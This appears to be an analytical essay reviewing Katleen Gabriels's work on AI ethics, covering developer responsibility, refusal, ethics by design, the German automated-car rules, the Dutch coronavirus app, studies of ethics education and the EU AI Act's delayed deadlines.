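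In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control, and that the makers of a machine that keeps learning after release can't fully know or control what it will do. He thought it would be unjust to blame them for its behaviour and senseless to blame the machine, so there may be nobody to hold responsible.

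The soap dispenser falls outside this gap because it learns nothing. The hospital algorithm Obermeyer studied also falls outside it, even though a computer derived it from data, because its developers could have compared its scores with patients' illnesses. Developers who cannot predict a particular output can often still foresee the kind of error a system will make. Matthias's argument holds for a system that fails, despite careful testing and monitoring, in a way no reasonable check would have revealed. Even then, someone decided to release an unpredictable system, and the company that profits from it can fairly be required to pay compensation.

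### What engineers can do against their employers

Developers may also foresee the harm but lack the authority to prevent it. For *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) interviewed 40 developers from around the world. In the previous five years, 27 had been unsure how to act ethically with a data set or model. Nine said there was nowhere to go for help. Four had known what was right but had been unable to do it, and three of them left their team or company. The fourth expected anyone who broke the company's rules to be blacklisted. The sample is small and made up of people who volunteered to talk about ethics, so it cannot show how common such conflicts are.

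One developer had worked on a bank's model for giving credit cards to people with no credit history. It used only demographic data and assigned much less credit to women than to men. The developer raised this with the boss, who answered, "Ah, it is what it is." The developer explained that staff were not supposed to say what the model was doing, but to "just say, 'It's the algorithm.'"

This developer knew enough to be responsible but had little power, while the boss had both knowledge and power. Gabriels holds designers to a higher standard than users because designers have more power, and by the same reasoning employers bear more responsibility than the engineers they can dismiss. An engineer who has reported a problem and been overruled has done part of their duty. Whether they must also resign depends on how serious the harm is and how much they would lose by leaving.

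### Conscience, refusal and Project Maven

Gabriels wrote about refusing work in her August 2020 column for Innovation Origins, which begins with an open letter from American mathematicians urging colleagues not to work with the police. They objected to biased data, and also to the way their involvement made policing methods look scientific when they were not. "It is simply too easy to create a 'scientific' veneer for racism," they wrote. On this view, experts can do wrong even if their code has no faults, because their involvement makes a bad practice look credible.

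Her historical model is Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War, but after the atomic bomb he refused military work. He declined to send one of his papers to an engineer working on guided missiles, in a letter that *The Atlantic* printed in January 1947. Wiener was a famous professor at MIT, so he risked far less by refusing than a developer who fears a blacklist would.

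Gabriels complains that companies ask whether something is legal before they ask whether it is ethical. Her example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to analyse drone footage. She writes that Google's partnership "only fell apart" once its employees objected. She is right about the order of events: more than 3,000 employees had signed a protest letter by April 2018, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Google's AI principles of June 2018 also ruled out weapons, though not all military work. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but Maven continued with other contractors, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025.

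Gabriels then discusses how people avoid feeling responsible. Psychologists call this moral disengagement, a term she links to a 1996 paper by Albert Bandura and colleagues. In her example, a chief executive who dismisses many employees says it will "save the company", which draws attention away from the people who suffer. Bandura also lists displacing responsibility onto someone else as a mechanism of moral disengagement. People who say "it's the algorithm" shift responsibility onto a machine, and saying "it wasn't on purpose" can also help them avoid responsibility if it ends the discussion.

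As a remedy, Gabriels turns to the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who, she writes, saw morality as an inner dialogue. Arendt saw thoughtlessness and slavish obedience as sources of evil. Gabriels suggests that more inner dialogue might do more good than more legislation.

Her own examples give little support to that suggestion. Self-examination can help people who suspect they are doing harm but have persuaded themselves otherwise, like the staff who blamed the algorithm. It will not help the designer of a soap dispenser discover that the sensor misses dark skin, because that requires knowledge of infrared light. At Google, employees needed thousands of signatures to get the company to act. Car-safety researchers had the relevant knowledge for decades, yet regulators still do not require a crash-test dummy modelled on an average woman.

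### What users can refuse

In later work, Gabriels looks at the responsibility she left to users in 2019. In *(Ref)using AI*, Gabriels, Verstrynge and Campagne (2024) argue that people have more options than using a technology or rejecting it. They cite Ike Kamphof's study of caregivers who worked with patient monitoring systems. When the data contradicted what a patient had told them, the caregivers sometimes ignored the data out of respect for the patient's right to their own version. The developers had not intended the systems to be used that way. In another case, a group of Dutch schools jointly negotiated better privacy terms with Google and Zoom.

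Both examples show that users can correct some of what designers get wrong, but their ability to do so depends heavily on the users' position. The caregivers were professionals with discretion, and the schools had bargaining power as a group. Gabriels and colleagues raise this problem when they note that not everyone can afford clothing that confuses facial recognition cameras.

In an essay in a report by the Flemish academy of sciences and arts (KVAB), Gabriels asks how far people with a valid reason, such as privacy, should have a right to refuse a "smart" technology that is part of public infrastructure. She opens with a news story from October 2023, when the Belgian grid operator Fluvius was about to bring its first court case against someone for refusing a smart electricity meter. She admits that she does not know the facts of the case.

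She argues that being able to refuse AI is a basic expression of personal autonomy, and points out that the law already recognises related rights, such as the rights to refuse unsafe work and to strike. As an example of what one persistent user can achieve, she cites the Austrian Max Schrems, who asked Facebook for his data in 2011 and found that the company held more than 1,200 pages on him. She ends by asking what form a right to refuse AI should take, but does not say what it would contain.

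Such a right would need limits, because one person's refusal can burden others who share the infrastructure. It would also help only people who know that a system is making decisions about them. If a hospital's software does not select a patient for extra nursing, the patient may never learn that the software was used.

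## Proposals for building ethics into design, and how they have fared

People cannot object to software they have never heard of, so somebody has to check it for bias before release. In 2019 Gabriels told Innovation Origins that *Regels voor robots* was a plea for ethics by design.

### From a value to a design decision

For Gabriels, ethics by design is mainly a habit of asking moral questions early. Others have turned it into a procedure. The one in AI4People Institute's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* starts with a commitment from top management and then has five phases: describing the system's purpose, assessing its likely impact, designing it, building it, and monitoring it after release. The organisation decides whether to proceed before design begins and again before the system goes live.

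The procedure borrows from value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the United States in the 1990s. Designers carry out conceptual, empirical and technical inquiries and move back and forth between them. An early project by Friedman's group dealt with cookies, the small files websites use to recognise returning visitors.

In the conceptual inquiry, the group identified informed consent as the value at stake. They took it to require that users know what a cookie does, understand it, and can freely accept or refuse it. In the technical inquiry, they compared browsers from 1995 to 1999 with this standard. Users had gained more options over those years, but the browsers still accepted every cookie by default and did not explain its possible harms or benefits. The group then altered the Mozilla browser to show cookies at the edge of the screen as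 they arrived. In the empirical inquiry, they studied people using it and concluded that asking for consent should distract users as little as possible, a condition they added to their account of informed consent.

The method can show what people value, but not whose values should take priority. Interviews about a CV-screening program might show that employers want speed and applicants want a fair hearing, but more interviews would not settle how much speed to give up. The AI4People Institute avoids part of this problem by starting from EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. But developers cannot determine from a charter right to equality which of several conflicting fairness measures to use.

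### What Gabriels asks for

Gabriels wants ethics courses to be compulsory for engineers. In *Algorithm and Blues*, a Maastricht University profile from autumn 2020, she extends the idea to medical students because algorithms already help doctors in some Belgian hospitals diagnose breast cancer. She expects such tools to become so accurate one day that not using them would be immoral.

Gabriels confirmed to Mascini, her interviewer at Innovation Origins, that the book also proposes an oath for engineers, modelled on the Hippocratic one, to act in the interest of human welfare. A medical regulator can stop a doctor who breaks professional rules from practising, but most software developers need no licence. Without a similar body to enforce it, an oath depends entirely on the conscience of the person who swears it.

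Gabriels also wants diverse, interdisciplinary teams in both design and policy-making, and she wants academics to take part in public debate. Researchers had warned about privacy since the 1970s, she told Maastricht University, but the public paid attention only after Edward Snowden's revelations and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. She also thinks politicians without a technical background are easy targets for people who use the excitement about AI to sell products.

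People need to know how well a system works to debate it publicly. In 2019 Gabriels published a short response to Agnieszka Landowska, who had written about the inaccuracy of emotion recognition software, which guesses people's feelings from signals such as facial expressions. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Gabriels elaborates on Landowska's "postulates" and adds that chatbots working as "AI therapists" pose considerable challenges for emotion recognition algorithms.

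An obvious remedy is for companies to publish their systems' error rates for different groups. These rates are hard to measure for systems that identify emotions, because developers need to know what each person really felt and often have only an observer's label.

### Why she offers no checklist

Gabriels says she teaches data scientists and designers who believe they can turn ethics into a decision tree. She thinks this is extremely difficult because moral rules depend on context. Even "Thou shalt not kill" has exceptions for self-defence and for soldiers. A programmer could add a branch for each exception, but would have to anticipate them all, and somebody would still have to judge whether a particular killing was self-defence. She also told Innovation Origins that morally fallible people cannot build an infallible system.

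Machine learning would let a system learn from examples instead of rules, but developers would still have to choose a definition of morality before training it. In her IO+ column *Can we teach Artificial Intelligence to make moral judgements?*, Gabriels imagines an algorithm that practises on millions of moral scenarios, much as the program AlphaGo practised the board game Go. The rules of Go determine who has won, but people disagree about what is morally right, so the definition developers choose determines what the system will judge to be right. Gabriels adds that the system might learn to prefer what is popular, and that a good moral judgement needs reasons as well as intuition.

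These are good arguments against leaving moral decisions to a procedure, but not against lists that stop people from forgetting things. "Test the sensor on dark skin" is a useful instruction under any plausible moral theory. Surgeons use checklists too, although they still have to judge for themselves whether an operation is worth the risk. The AI4People Institute includes a checklist in its report. Gabriels accepts that engineers need rules, but objects to the idea that following them could replace judgement.

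### The German rules for automated cars

Gabriels points to the German code for self-driving cars as a good example of such rules. An ethics commission set up by the German transport minister published the code in its report in June 2017. The code has twenty rules with long explanations, and Gabriels told Innovation Origins that it is not "a checklist of twenty rules". One rule states that programmers cannot settle genuine life-and-death dilemmas in advance in a way that is beyond ethical dispute.

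The rule she singles out forbids a car's software, in an unavoidable accident, to distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A utilitarian who counted years of life would save a child before a pensioner, so the commission's rule illustrates her point that the choice of moral theory determines what the machine does.

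It also conflicts with what many people say they want. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment by researchers at MIT, participants chose whom a crashing car should spare, and they tended to favour the young. Gabriels says the Germans adopted one of the experiment's results, that human life takes priority over animal life. The commission did adopt that priority, but it can hardly have taken it from the MIT team, which published its results only in 2018. Participants' preferences also varied between countries. Gabriels wants countries to settle such questions internationally, which would require some to give up a rule their citizens prefer.

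The ban on weighing people's lives by their personal characteristics became binding law in 2021. Germany's Road Traffic Act now applies it to driverless vehicles when they cannot avoid endangering someone, and requires them to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority.

This is a clear success for a rule that began as ethical advice, but it covers only part of the problem. A car whose cameras detect children later than adults would brake later for them and hit more of them, without ever choosing between people. Gabriels warns that dilemmas about whom to hit narrow the debate about self-driving cars, and that a car could often simply brake.

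### The Dutch coronavirus app

Gabriels's other example of good practice is the Dutch coronavirus app. She praised its makers for including citizens and ethicists from the beginning and for being open about the trade-offs between privacy and public health, though the early stages were less orderly than this suggests. In April 2020 the health ministry invited companies to submit apps, tested seven in public over a weekend, and rejected them all. It then developed its own app, CoronaMelder, and published the code. Peter-Paul Verbeek, the philosopher who wrote about guns, was one of the experts who prepared an ethical analysis for the ministry.

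CoronaMelder, which became available nationwide in October 2020, used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other, without tracking their location. The record of encounters stayed on the phones, so the health service received no list of contacts. Users learned when they had been near an infected person, but not who it was. A temporary law also forbade anyone to make others use the app. These choices protected privacy and freedom, but they left contact tracers unable to call the people the app had warned.

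The app seems to have done little to slow the epidemic. Ter Haar and colleagues (2023) examined Dutch test data from December 2020 to June 2021 and found that only about 2% of tests followed a warning from the app. Ordinary contact tracing did not do much better, at 2–5%. They suggested the app could have achieved more if more people had used it and if warnings didn't have to go through contact tracers first.

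Privacy also depended on companies outside the design process. CoronaMelder relied on software that Apple and Google had built into their phones. In April 2021 the ministry stopped sending warnings for two days because a fault in Google's part could let other Android apps read data that should have stayed private. The Dutch team had to wait for Google to fix the fault.

Gabriels is right that the trade-offs were open to public discussion, and that matters even if an app achieves little. But people can accept a loss of privacy for the sake of public health only if public health benefits, so whether a technology works should be one of the first ethical questions about it.

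### Do codes and courses change what engineers do?

The closest test of Gabriels's oath is a study of a professional code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short dilemmas, such as whether to write software that cheats an emissions test. About half saw the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society. The others read only that their fictional company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma.

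Reading a code once for a survey is a weak substitute for swearing an oath in public, so this result does not refute Gabriels. The emissions dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, and none of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing to do so. This may be because students who follow such news care more about ethics, but the finding still gives some support to Gabriels's teaching through cases like Fadell's phone and the soap dispenser.

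In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues surveyed 464 computing students and professionals. Those who had taken an ethics or professionalism course were more confident that they could act ethically and that workplaces would respond to their concerns. But they also scored somewhat higher on techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve any problem. That score partly measured agreement that a large enough data set can overcome any bias in how it was collected. Gabriels would want a course to teach the opposite. Since the survey compared people at one point in time, it cannot show that the courses caused either difference.

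Students who are taught ethics may still give it little weight when they look for a job. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States to rank what mattered to them in a job. Pay came first and ethical concerns came last of the six listed criteria, although nearly all respondents attended universities that taught some ethics. One wrote that they would "take internships from Satan" to avoid homelessness. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether respondents would have cared even less about ethics without the teaching.

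More hopefully, the same survey found that about 22% of the final-year students and recent graduates were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, although respondents estimated that only 1% of people in their field felt that way. Students who think nobody else cares have little reason to speak up, but a course could correct this mistake by getting them to talk to each other.

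*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined what engineers built rather than what they said in surveys. The researchers asked about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them students on an intensive course, to write programs that predict people's mathematical ability from job-application details. They randomly assigned the engineers to groups, giving one group representative training data and the others skewed data. One of the groups with skewed data also received a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and another received the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting skewed samples.

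Most of the bias in the predictions came from the data, which supports Gabriels's emphasis on it. The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing random variation, not bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias. But most did not follow it, and this group's programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Engineers therefore need to practise the techniques for removing bias, not just be told to watch for it, which suggests that an ethics course should include technical exercises.

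Longer conversations may reveal problems that a reminder cannot. For *A Bias Network Approach (BNA) to Encourage Ethical Reflection Among AI Developers*, Arriagada-Bruneau, López and Davidoff (2025) spent two hours with three developers of a program that reads referrals on Chilean hospital waiting lists, asking about each decision and mapping how one bias had led to another. The developers realised that they had trained the program only on referrals longer than 100 characters, which excluded many short dental referrals. Even so, dental referrals made up 41% of the examples they had labelled, compared with 12% of all the data, partly because the team happened to include a dentist.

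One developer admitted that "the only thing we truly cared about was getting the best performance". The hospitals had not yet started using the program, so the team still had time to act on what it had noticed. The study shows the developers reflecting on their work, but it covers only one small team and does not show that they later built anything differently.

### What diverse teams add

Gabriels expects diverse teams to notice more. In Cowgill's experiment, women and members of minorities did not write less biased programs than other engineers. But when the researchers averaged the predictions of a man's program and a woman's, the predictions improved, because the two programs' errors were more independent. Two men's programs tended to make the same errors, which averaging left in place. This result supports mixed teams without assuming, as the usual argument does, that some members are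 better at spotting discrimination.

Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, claim more than their results support. They had 27 pairs of students rank proposed features for a loan-approval program, including eight that risked unfairness. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member firmly rejected an average of 5.2 of these eight, compared with 4.3 for the other pairs. But the pairs with an LGBTQ member also gave top priority to fewer of the features that promoted fairness, 1.7 compared with 2.2. The sample was too small for significance tests, and the researchers decided to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after the sessions, because it divided the pairs almost evenly.

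Neither experiment tests the soap-dispenser case, where a colleague with dark skin would probably notice the fault just by washing their hands. But no team includes every kind of user, so even a diverse team has to test its product on people outside it.

### Ethics washing and the option not to build

Companies can adopt all these measures for show. *Towards a Human Rights-Based Approach to Ethical AI Governance in Europe* (2024) describes "ethics washing" as a display of moral values that plays no part in product decisions. It cites a count of at least 84 voluntary ethics initiatives for AI. People with a commercial interest in AI often write and oversee these codes, and nobody can enforce them. Paul Nemitz, an EU official, argues that such codes cannot resolve conflicts of interest between companies and the public.

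Gabriels is open to this objection, since a company could send its engineers to a course, have them swear an oath and change nothing else. She does recognise the commercial pressure. She told Maastricht University that Facebook has a financial reason to fight fake news, but that its shareholders want it to do so as cheaply as possible. When the company banned the QAnon conspiracy movement, it also removed a Belgian satirical magazine by mistake. She suggests elsewhere that inner dialogue might do more good than legislation, but she also worries that politicians may underestimate the need for regulation.

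The Dutch-based philosopher Nolen Gertz makes a more basic objection, that AI ethicists assume AI is here to stay and then ask only how to make it as ethical as possible. He wants them to ask first whether AI is a benefit at all, for whom, and who gets to decide. He makes this argument in the abstract of a 2025 lecture in Maastricht, "Why AI Ethics is Unethical", which the University of Twente published.

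Gertz's criticism applies to ethics by design when the process begins after a company has decided to sell a product, but not to the method itself. A conceptual inquiry can conclude that nobody should build the system, and the AI4People procedure has an approval stage at which an organisation could stop, provided someone at that stage has the authority to refuse. Gabriels has defended refusing both to build AI and to use it, so the criticism fits her less well than it fits a company that considers ethics only at the end.

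### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union answered Gertz's question for a few uses of AI by banning them in its AI Act, in force since August 2024. Employers and schools, for example, may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also turns parts of ethics by design into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including programs that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help courts and police.

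Article 10 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must also state what they assume the data measures. Under such a rule, the makers of the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer studied would have had to state that they were using cost as a proxy for illness. Developers must also look for and take steps against biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in predictive policing. Other articles require them to declare how accurate the system is, including for particular groups where appropriate. The Act does not specify which measure of fairness they should use.

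Companies do not yet have to follow these rules. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates for high-risk systems. In December 2026 the position is:

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Bans, including most emotion recognition at work and school | Since February 2025 |
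| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Data and bias rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From August 2028 |

Until then, a rejected job applicant in the EU can rely on older anti-discrimination laws and on data protection law, but not on Article 10. The amendments also simplify smaller organisations' duties and, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, expand restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic and writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who worry about biased hiring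 software have the opposite reason to object, because the delay gives developers 16 more months without these duties.

Gabriels has been studying the moral underpinnings of the Act since 2023 as part of REMIT, an EU-funded project led by her university that runs until 2027. Her staff page at Maastricht University describes the research but names no publications from it.
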